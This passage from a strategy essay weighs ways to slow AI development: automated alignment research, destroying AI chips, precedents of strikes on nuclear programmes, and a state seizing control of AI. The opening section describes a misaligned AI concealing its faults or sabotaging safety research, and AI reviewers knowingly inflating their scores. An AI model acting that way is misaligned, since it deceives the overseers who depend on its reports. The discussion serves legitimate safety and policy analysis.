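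Another objection is that an AI capable of solving alignment may itself be unsafe. In Arbital's example, human minds do the alignment research, and the AI only builds a scanner, which doesn't require it to understand people. An AI that does the research itself has to understand how AIs deceive their developers and how developers try to catch them. A misaligned AI could use that knowledge to hide its own faults or provide a solution that doesn't work. In terms of Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts, for this approach to work, AI would have to become able to solve alignment before it became too dangerous to use.

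*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan to automate safety research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Developers would use each generation of AI to gather evidence that the next one is safe, and gradually hand over more of the work. But the research can only use indirect measures of alignment, and AIs may make mistakes that no human would make or think to look for. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about six in a million, compared with 30% for ten copies of one model that always miss the same flaws.

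Supporters can reply that checking research is easier than doing it. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but buried them among minor complaints. Both papers they reviewed were bad, so nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have recognised good research. Epoch's results are more worrying because the models there knowingly inflated their scores. The Kirgis team found no significant cheating of this kind, so the behaviour isn't universal, but a developer needs more assurance than that before trusting an AI with its own successor.

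A more cautious approach is to give AI only work that people can check reliably, and to let humans choose the questions and judge the answers. If 30% of the work still has to proceed at human speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to about 3.3 times, however fast the AI is. A six-month lead then allows at most 20 months' worth of research at human speed. If alignment takes longer than that, the developer must either trust AI with that 30% or find a way to hold back its rivals.

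## Destroying the world's AI chips

The standard example of holding back every rival at once is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train most AI systems. Yudkowsky made the example famous in *AGI Ruin*, though he doesn't advocate it. It is a good test case because few single acts could set AI development back further, so if it wouldn't be enough, smaller acts of destruction wouldn't be either.

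### What Yudkowsky used it for

Yudkowsky used the example of burning GPUs to convey how capable an AI would have to be to stop everyone else, without naming anything he would recommend. He expected that politicians and the public would not consider any real pivotal act. Because the example slightly overstates the power required, he could tell anyone who took offence that he didn't advocate it. If it weren't an overstatement, he added, burning GPUs would be the least demanding act that works, and he could no longer deny wanting it.

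He also rejected it because the AI would have to find chips all over the Earth without harming anything else, and he thought aligning an AI to do that would be harder than aligning one for the easiest pivotal act he could see. But he found the example useful for testing alignment proposals. He wrote that many clever-sounding ones fail when someone asks how to use them to align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs.

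The example therefore shows how powerful an AI must be, but not whether the world would be safe afterwards. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed only that burning all GPUs would stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

### What would survive

The example has to mean every chip specialised for AI, not just GPUs, because Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which aren't GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026.

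Destroying the world's AI chips also has to mean destroying very nearly all of them. By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that training a cutting-edge AI with 2025 methods takes more than 100,000 chips. If 1% of the January stock survived, that would leave about 150,000 H100-equivalents. They would be no use for a large training run while scattered across thousands of places, but a government could collect them.

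Dispersed ownership is another obstacle. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Destroying all of their chips and no others would still leave over four million H100-equivalents.

Ordinary processors would also survive. In a 2021 discussion of the example, one participant recalled research in which a cluster of them had competed with the GPUs of the time. The book's supplement says AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster than consumer processors on AI work, so replacing 100,000 AI chips would take at least millions of ordinary processors. That would be a poor way to train a large model, though it would become more practical as algorithms improved. The same participant expected chip designers to study how the destroyers identified forbidden chips, and then to design an AI chip that passed as a permitted one.

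What researchers have learned would survive the destruction of the chips. Papers, code and trained models are stored on ordinary hard drives, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it. Whoever rebuilt the hardware would start from the methods and models of 2026. Research on algorithms would slow down without chips for experiments but continue, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips a rival had to replace.

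The biggest gap is that chip factories can make more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If factories sell one unit of computing power in the first nine months, then two, four and eight, they have sold 15 units in total, and they sell 16 in the next nine months. Each period's sales roughly equal all earlier sales combined, so if every AI chip vanished and the factories carried on as planned, they would replace the entire stock in about nine months. A rival who needed only 100,000 H100-equivalents could get them from less than five days of Broadcom's recent TPU shipments.

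Destroying the chips alone would thus gain less than a year. One defender of pivotal acts conceded in the comments on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that melting the GPUs would not really be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones.

### Is losing every chip factory pivotal?

The participants in the 2021 discussion also considered what would happen if the world lost every chip factory. One of them called this big but not pivotal, because a generation later the world would be different but not obviously better. By then, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that old server farms could run AGI.

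Someone replied that whether ten extra years would be pivotal depends on how soon one expects the catastrophe. He said that if he thought AI would kill everyone within six months to two years, he would definitely call ten extra years pivotal, because researchers would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Bensinger then quoted Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. Another comment concluded that destroying every factory seemed borderline by that standard.

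A simple calculation supports the man who wanted the ten years. Suppose that solving alignment could take anywhere from one year to 64, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely, so that it is as likely to take one to two years as 32 to 64. (The figures are invented.) If researchers have t years, their chance of finishing in time is

P(t) = log₂(t) / 6.

They have a 17% chance with two years and a 60% chance with twelve. For someone who expected the catastrophe in thirty years, the same ten-year delay would raise the chance only from 82% to 89%. In Yudkowsky's card game, a jump from 17% to 60% would look much more like a pivotal card than a merely desirable one.

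In 2021, a two-year deadline was hypothetical. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows development, is now little more than a year away. For people who accept that estimate, a ten-year delay would be very valuable, even though it would leave a 40% chance of failure in the example. Their opponent was still right that a delay ends. The two were applying different versions of the duration test, and each was right about his own version.

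The calculation makes the doubtful assumptions that the delay lasts ten years and that researchers work as well without AI chips as with them.

### How long rebuilding would take

The best evidence on how long rebuilding would take comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. SemiWiki reported that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full production. The total is three to five years.

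The time it takes to build a chip factory depends heavily on where it is. Figures from Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, put the time from permits and design to first production at about 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large factory in Taiwan took about 20, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delays to slow permits and to builders who don't work around the clock, both of which a government in a hurry could change.

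Experience also speeds up building. TSMC spent five years on its first Arizona factory but expects later American ones to take two years or less, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC will be producing cutting-edge chips in the U.S. faster*. But a factory isn't ready to produce chips as soon as the building is finished. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the second Arizona factory was already built but that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, more than a year later.

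Companies can also build many factories at once. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Rebuilding twenty factories therefore wouldn't take twenty times as long as rebuilding one, and a rival would need only the first one rebuilt.

All of these factories went up while the rest of the industry was intact, so TSMC could order machines from its usual suppliers and send engineers from its other sites. If the suppliers were gone too, rebuilding would take much longer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that replicating the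 whole supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. Scher and colleagues write that if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a new attempt.

These two estimates come from the same organisation, MIRI, so they don't confirm each other. They also describe one country working alone. Several countries rebuilding together could employ the engineers who had designed and run the lost machines, and copying a known design is usually quicker than inventing it. A rough formula for the rebuild time is

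rebuild time = the longer of (time to put up the building, time to replace the machines) + time to reach full production.

If the companies that make chipmaking machines survive, Wei's figures imply a delay of three to five years, an estimate based on existing factories. If they don't survive, the delay reaches ten years only if replacing the machines takes eight or nine. Nobody has ever had to replace them without their makers, so the ten-year figure is an educated guess about machines and skills.

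| What the world loses | What survives | Time until large-scale training is possible again |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | Factories, machine makers, staff | Less than a year |
| All AI chips and all chip factories | Machine makers, staff, designs | About three to five years |
| All AI chips, all chip factories and the machine makers | Designs and some of the staff | Perhaps a decade or more |

Each step down the table also does more damage outside AI. TSMC makes its 3-nanometre chips, among the most advanced it sells, for phones and cars as well as AI, so destroying the factories would soon create shortages of phones and cars. One participant in the 2021 discussion described a tradeoff in which destroying more computers slows AGI more but also disrupts the economy more. Sparing the factories that make phone chips would shorten the time needed to rebuild, because a factory that can make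 a phone processor today could probably make an AI chip before long. TSMC already shifts production between three generations of chips as demand changes.

### Destroying once and preventing for good

In Yudkowsky's 2021 version of the example, an act would count if it melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", rather than cause a "brief spasmodic costly delay".

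Destroying the chips happens once, but preventing people from rebuilding them takes an organisation that watches for new factories and hidden chips, decides what counts as a violation, and can close a factory even if the host country's government objects. It has to keep doing this for as long as the protection is supposed to last.

Writers who favour controlling hardware disagree about how hard it would be to monitor data centres. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that governments should concentrate on chip production because data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more optimistic about detecting data centres. A hundred thousand AI chips use about as much electricity as the same number of American homes, and satellites can spot the buildings and power lines. Even a data centre inside a mountain with its own diesel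 generators would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day to run 200,000 chips.

Both can be right because they concern sites of different sizes, and a site with 2,000 chips isn't conspicuous the way one with 200,000 is. A factory for advanced chips can't shrink like that, because it needs enormous machines from a single supplier. Watching production is therefore more dependable in the long run, but it wouldn't catch chips that survived the destruction. An enforcer would have to find those as well, or accept that a patient government might collect enough of them.

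Enforcement would take force as well as inspectors. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that if an AGI team melted the GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and then rebuild the factories in a more hostile world. He concluded that the team would need an AI able to defeat every army and would more or less have to become a world government. Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2021, saying that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes preventing things "from falling over immediately afterwards".

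Someone else answered that anyone who could destroy all the world's GPUs could also take the further steps needed to suppress rivals. That seems right for the imaginary AI in the example. But in that case, the AI's continuing power over everyone else protects the world, and destroying the chips contributes only a little. A group without that power would gain only the time it took others to rebuild.

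Getting rid of the hardware does still help an enforcer, because it makes enforcement more forgiving. Let d be the time it takes to notice that somebody is rebuilding, r the time it takes to agree on a response and carry it out, and B the rebuild time. The enforcer succeeds if

d + r < B.

Suppose a group of governments needs six months to notice a violation of the ban and six months to act on it. If a violator can rebuild its chip supply in nine months, the governments are three months too late. If rebuilding takes ten years, they have nine years to spare, and could stop enforcing the ban for a few years during a political crisis without disaster. The same reasoning applies to existing chips, because a government that keeps a large stock of them has little to rebuild.

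Scher and colleagues raise the objection that their draft treaty should destroy existing AI chips instead of letting them keep running under supervision. A country that broke the treaty might build a dangerous AI quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. Intervening would be much easier if the chips and their supply chain were gone. Scher and colleagues kept the chips because they wanted people to be able to keep using today's AI, and they believed that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

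Governments could agree to have the chips "decommissioned". They could buy up the chips, scrap them and close the factories by law, which would require neither an attack nor a powerful AI. In another discussion of the same idea, one participant argued that if a small number of officials in the United States and China were truly convinced of the danger, they could negotiate to slow hardware progress, and that this would be far better than bombing factories. Rebuilding would take about as long after an agreed closure as after an attack, but governments that had agreed would have less reason to start right away. The closest evidence of what governments do when they haven't agreed comes from attacks on nuclear sites.

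### How the example does on the four tests

The table compares two cases. In the first, the world loses all its AI chips and their whole supply chain once, with no further intervention. In the second, somebody also prevents rebuilding.

| Test | Destruction alone | Destruction and continued prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Passes the lenient version. Fails the strict one if even 1% of the chips survive in usable form | Passes the strict version only if the enforcer also finds the surviving chips |
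| Duration | Passes the lenient version. Fails the strict one unless the work takes less time than rebuilding | Can pass the strict version for as long as enforcement lasts |
| Robustness | Fails against deliberate rebuilding | Depends on whether the enforcer can overrule any government |
| Handover | Fails, because it comes with no plan for the time gained | Fails until somebody says what would justify the "unlock" |

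Destroying the chips alone would gain about nine months, enough for the shortest period in the lenient version of the duration requirement but not the longest. Destroying the factories as well would gain three to five years and meet the lenient version in full. Even a decade would meet the strict version only if researchers finished their work in that time. If the work took fifteen years, people would face the same danger for the last five, because they would have new chips and the knowledge they had before.

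The low score for handover is less surprising given how much alignment research depends on chips. The automated alignment research of 2026 and experiments on large models run on the same hardware as other AI work. Many researchers also expect alignment to become easier as they study more capable AIs. One participant in the discussion about bombing factories was fairly optimistic about pivotal acts that need no AI, and thought humanity could manage well enough with the computers of the 2010s. But he was confused about what to do without a plan for making progress on alignment during the years when hardware is scarce.

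Theoretical alignment research would continue, along with experiments on small models. Enhancing human intelligence, which Soares prefers, depends less on AI chips than most alignment research does, but it is slow. Even if the first children with greatly enhanced intelligence were born within a year of the chips' destruction, they would be about nine when a ten-year delay ended.

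## What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Since 1981, Israel and the United States have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. These are the best-documented cases of states using force to stop another state from developing a dangerous technology, and most are old enough to show how long the effect lasted.

A country can get the material for a nuclear bomb by running a reactor and extracting plutonium from the used fuel, or by enriching uranium, usually in thousands of centrifuges. Reactors and enrichment also have civilian uses, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects them to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

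A claim that an attack delayed a bomb by five years compares the date when the target could build one with the date when it could have done so without the attack. Nobody can observe the second date, so scholars can agree about everything that happened after an attack and still disagree about whether it worked.

### Iraq after 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, has argued that Iraq never fully resumed its programme. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in The American Conservative, disputes that claim.

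The most detailed evidence comes from *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources that outsiders could not reach before the 2003 invasion. They included interviews with several of the programme's scientists, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting before the raid. The government had arrested two senior nuclear scientists, and the war with Iran was using up its money. The reactor was also poorly suited to making weapons, according to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

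Iraq started a secret nuclear weapons programme only after the raid. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), said it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports a smaller, tenfold increase in staff and money, and dates the start of work on the weapon itself to 1987. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq was grossly inefficient but was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the attack.

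The raid did make Iraq's task harder. France refused to help any further, so Iraq had to give up on plutonium from the reactor and enrich uranium instead, which is more difficult and takes longer. But this supports the case for the raid only if Iraq would otherwise have used Osirak to make a bomb. The American scholar Richard Betts, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, doubted that the reactor route would have been much faster, because Iraq would also have needed a plant to extract the plutonium.

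The critics' case has weaknesses too. Scientists interviewed after 2003 had reasons to describe their early work as harmless, and Saddam Hussein might have ordered a larger programme during the eight-year war with Iran even without the attack. Still, if the attack had set Iraq back many years, the country should have been much further from a bomb in 1990.

Iraq let inspectors confirm that the reactor was gone, then built the new programme in secret. Its scale surprised the UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had also tried and failed, shortly before that war, to make a weapon from enriched fuel that France had supplied for the reactor. Iraq still had that fuel, some of its most dangerous material, after the bombing destroyed the reactor building.

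Iraq didn't strike back at Israel at the time, but Israel still had to prepare for retaliation. Aviam Sela, who flew in one of the command aircraft, later calculated that the operation cost about $10 million and that Israel had spent another $90 million by 1990 on protecting its facilities, according to iHLS's *Destroying the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*.

Iraq's programme ended in 1991, after the country lost a war and had to accept years of sanctions and inspections, with inspectors who had the power to dismantle what they found. Yadlin is right that Iraq never got a bomb, but that was not because of the raid alone.

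### Syria after 2007

Israel's September 2007 attack on a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, is the strongest example for those who think such strikes succeed. US intelligence concluded that the building was a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type, well suited to making plutonium. Syria is not known to have built a replacement in the nineteen years since.

Syria hid the evidence instead. Within weeks it had cleared away the ruins, and it later put up a new building on the site. It denied that there had ever been a reactor and let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused further visits for many years. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

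Syria did not retaliate. Israel kept silent about the attack until 2018, which allowed President Assad to act as though nothing important had happened. He might have felt obliged to respond if Israel had boasted about it.

It is less clear how much of the nineteen years to credit to the attack. Syria's programme depended on one reactor and on a foreign supplier whose help the attack exposed. Civil war broke out in 2011, and Assad lost control of the area. The war would probably have stopped any attempt to rebuild. But the war also strengthens the case for the attack, because Islamic State held that part of the desert for several years and might otherwise have captured a working reactor.

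### Iran and Stuxnet

In about 2009 and 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and put roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 out of action. Researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back by 18 months to two years, the *New York Times* reported in 2012. Outside experts were more sceptical, since Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout 2010. Even if Stuxnet caused a delay, Iran had more than replaced the lost machines within four years, with about 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013.

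Inspectors kept visiting Natanz and counting centrifuges, and outsiders worked out the extent of the damage partly from the inspectors' reports. Iran did not retaliate with missiles, but US officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, where an attack in 2012 wiped about 30,000 computers.

The 2015 nuclear agreement held Iran back for longer. Under it, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. The agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018.

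### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the main enrichment plants. In an early assessment, US military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute could identify no way for the bombed plants to produce weapons-grade uranium. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, judged in *The Israel–Iran War* that the attacks had "effectively crippled" the programme.

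Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. Iran hasn't said what happened to this uranium, and nobody outside the country can account for it, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting, its inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

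On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran retaliated by attacking Israel and an American base in Qatar. It also accused the head of the IAEA of bias, as Alvira (2026) describes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Six months later, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that Iran was still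 disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and that the war was running down American military stocks.

Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's chief expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not resume at the bombed sites, and in September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Iran says nobody can expect normal inspections of a country under continuous attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). A government that expects more bombing does have a reason to keep the location of its remaining equipment secret, though Western governments call Iran's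 position stonewalling.

Nobody can yet say whether Iran is rebuilding. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, in autumn 2025 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*, 2026). Satellite images show more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time (Bermudez, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). Parts of the complex are up to 100 metres underground, where even the largest conventional American bombs might not destroy them. But Trump said in late November that the United States had not seen any real activity in the area recently.

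Iran is also digging quickly at a new site between Isfahan and Natanz. One analyst said in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) that it could be a missile base, while the Institute for Science and International Security could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Inspectors on the ground might be able to settle the question within hours.

The Pentagon's estimated delay of one to two years would have ended between June 2026 and June 2027. The attacks of 2026 have presumably moved that window, but any new estimate is largely a guess without knowledge of where the uranium and the surviving centrifuges are.

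### Sixteen attacks compared

After the Syrian raid, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps listed every attack on nuclear facilities since 1941 that they could find, and cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. Their study of the consequences covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, including Allied attacks on German facilities in the Second World War and Iraqi attacks on the unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s.

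They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when other countries are most likely to condemn an attack as illegal.

The evidence for the peacetime result is thin. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, on Iraq and on Syria, and Braut-Hegghammer disputes the benefit of the Iraq strike. Attackers also choose their targets. If they mostly strike when they expect success, the average result will overstate what an attack on a harder target could achieve.

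Their article gave three reasons to expect less from an attack on Iran. Its facilities were spread out, some of them might be secret, and its own experts could rebuild without much foreign help. The 2025 strikes partly contradicted the first reason by destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The warning about secret facilities now looks much stronger.

### When the delay lasted

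The four cases differ in ways that help to explain the results.

| Attack | Target's own expertise | What outsiders did afterwards | How long the delay lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Limited at first | Little, until the war of 1991 | Disputed, with a larger programme within a few years |
| Syria, 2007 | Limited, with North Korean help | Exposed the project | Nineteen years so far, helped by civil war |
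| Iran, Stuxnet | Extensive | Sanctions, then the 2015 agreement | Two years at most |
| Iran, 2025 | Extensive | A second war within nine months | Unknown |

Reliance on foreign suppliers made both reactors hard to replace. That didn't stop Iraq, because Saddam had the will and the money to try another route. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that attacks discourage states that have barely begun, have mixed effects on those halfway there, and may speed up those that can already make their own material. Syria fits this pattern, but Iraq fits it less well, since it had little of its own in 1981 and responded by building much more. She allowed for such exceptions by adding that the outcome also depends on the threats a state faces.

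She thought an attack needs a political follow-up that gives the target less reason to want the weapon. "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" she asked. This is the handover test in a different setting. The West Point political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for attacks that succeed militarily but leave the attacker less safe in the long run.

Inspections are part of the explanation too. As with a ban on chips, other governments have to notice a violation and respond before the violator finishes rebuilding. An attack lengthens the rebuild time, but it can lengthen detection even more. Suppose a country needs six months to make a bomb, inspectors would notice within one month, and other governments need three months to act. They have two months to spare. Now an attack raises the six months to 24, and the country expels the inspectors. If outsiders then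 take 22 months to notice the new effort, they will act a month too late, even though the attack quadrupled the time the country needed. (All these figures are invented.)

Rauf (2025) made the same point about Iran in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calling the strikes a major blow to the verification system as well as to the nuclear programme. Stuxnet left the inspectors in place but caused little delay. None of the four attacks produced both a long delay and good information about what the target did next.

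### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest data centres are harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which can be built inside a mountain, but smaller AI projects are harder to detect than nuclear ones. Inspectors in Syria found uranium particles nine months after the attack there, whereas a deleted training run leaves no such traces. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA that already knows where the chips are, so an attacker would start with worse information than Israel had in 2025.

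Every target so far was also a single state without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War and decided against it. The leading AI developers are now in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Threats of sabotage might still restrain them, but an attack could start a far worse war than the one with Iran. It would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, whereas destroying al-Kibar stopped the only reactor of its kind in Syria.

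Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Civilian power stations don't need uranium enriched to 60%, so a large stock of it is a warning, and attackers could destroy the enrichment plants while leaving the power station at Bushehr alone. The chips that might train a dangerous AI also run ordinary AI services for more than a billion people. An attacker couldn't spare those services, and its own companies would probably depend on some of the factories it destroyed.

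Recovery could be slower for AI hardware than it was for Iran's centrifuges, because chip factories and their machines take years to replace. In this respect, a country that lost its chips would be more like Iraq or Syria, which depended on foreign suppliers, than Iran. But the amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changes over decades, while the number of chips needed for an AI keeps falling. If that number halves every year, a country that spends three years rebuilding would need only an eighth of the chips it lost.

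The largest difference with AI is that software is easy to copy. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) pointed out that Israel could not destroy what Iran had learned, and that more efficient centrifuges would let Iran rebuild faster. But Iran can't turn that knowledge into a weapon until it has made or recovered enough uranium, and it can't duplicate the uranium it has. A trained AI model is ready to use, and its owner can copy it in hours, store the copies in several countries, and run it on far fewer chips than training required. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks work best long before the weapon exists. An attacker who waited until an AI model had been trained would have to find every copy.

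## One state or company taking control of AI development

An attack on a rival's laboratories or chips delays the rival only until it rebuilds. For a longer delay, a state or company could try to get far enough ahead in AI to stop everyone else and keep them stopped. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-developed an economic model of growth and existential risk, each described an American version of this plan.

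### The US National Project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this scenario the US National Project. The US government takes control of the leading American AI companies, or backs one of them, and slows other countries down with measures such as export controls on chips. The government then automates AI research until it has systems far smarter than human experts. These systems help it gain a decisive strategic advantage (a military lead too large for any other country to resist), which it uses to control AI development everywhere.

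MIRI thinks the government may well attempt such a project, but considers it far too dangerous. The agenda lists seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they would occur. China might overtake it, terrorists might get hold of its technology, or war might break out. Progress might stall for lack of chips or ideas, or the AI might turn out to be misaligned. Even an aligned AI might not give its owners a decisive advantage. If it did, they might abuse that advantage, or fear abuse so much that they never used it.

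Aschenbrenner hoped that a large lead would let the United States deal with misalignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the country could "cash in" part of its lead on extra alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But the project has to do everything within the same lead. If it is six months ahead and uses four months for alignment, it has two left to turn a better AI into control over the world's chips. One participant in a 2022 discussion of such plans pointed out that thinking is a small part of engineering. Standard electronic parts alone took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and a new kind of machine rarely works on the first attempt. An act that needed only hacking would be quicker.

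MIRI's agenda also includes the question of what the project would aim for. It might be safer to pursue one specific strategic capability than to build a superintelligence and then look for a use for it. The planners would have to know whether destroying nuclear arsenals and AI hardware was enough, and whether other countries could retaliate. After a victory, they would have to find the least intervention in other countries that keeps the world stable, avoid a permanent authoritarian regime, and reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction.

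The agenda notes that a successful project could leave its superintelligent AIs to work out what the least intervention would be. That only works if the AIs are aligned, and the leaders have to decide how much power to acquire before such advisers exist. So far, the plan's only answer to the handover test is the hope that a future AI will supply one.

### The harm done by planning it

Andrew Critch objected in 2022 to even planning a project to take control of AI development, because other people start reacting to it before it has done anything. He repeated in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory that intends to destroy the world's GPUs frightens everyone else. He accepted that letting other projects continue would probably end in catastrophe, but denied that the first developer of a safe AGI should therefore plan to destroy those projects' hardware.

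Staff who see everyone outside as an adversary will find it hard to cooperate with other laboratories, and as the team grows they will trust each other less too. Once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can shut them down, which makes a rash decision more likely. Critch wanted humanity to be able to destroy runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but did not want to leave this to the companies building AGI. Those companies could show their most alarming results to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology.

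Several people replied that alarming results don't reliably lead to regulation. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, even though everyone knows what a plague is and the research earns little money. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that banned first. Another commenter said that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for everyone's reactions. Critch answered that this ignored the fear and panic that the project leading up to the act would already have caused.

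Neither side calculated anything, so "orders of magnitude" was only an impression, but Critch's critic was right to ask for a comparison. A third participant proposed a compromise in which nobody founds a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a careful developer who happens to become able to do it goes ahead. Careful developers would not need to race each other, since each would be equally happy for another to win, but American and Chinese developers hardly see each other that way.

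Someone else expressed Critch's worry as a game between two equally capable developers. Suppose each attempt to build AGI has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each developer values a catastrophe at −1, no AGI at 0, its own success at 1 and its rival's success at 0.5. These figures are invented. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

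| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.4 |
| Race, if the first to succeed stops the other | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Race, if nobody can stop the other | −0.2 | −0.72 |

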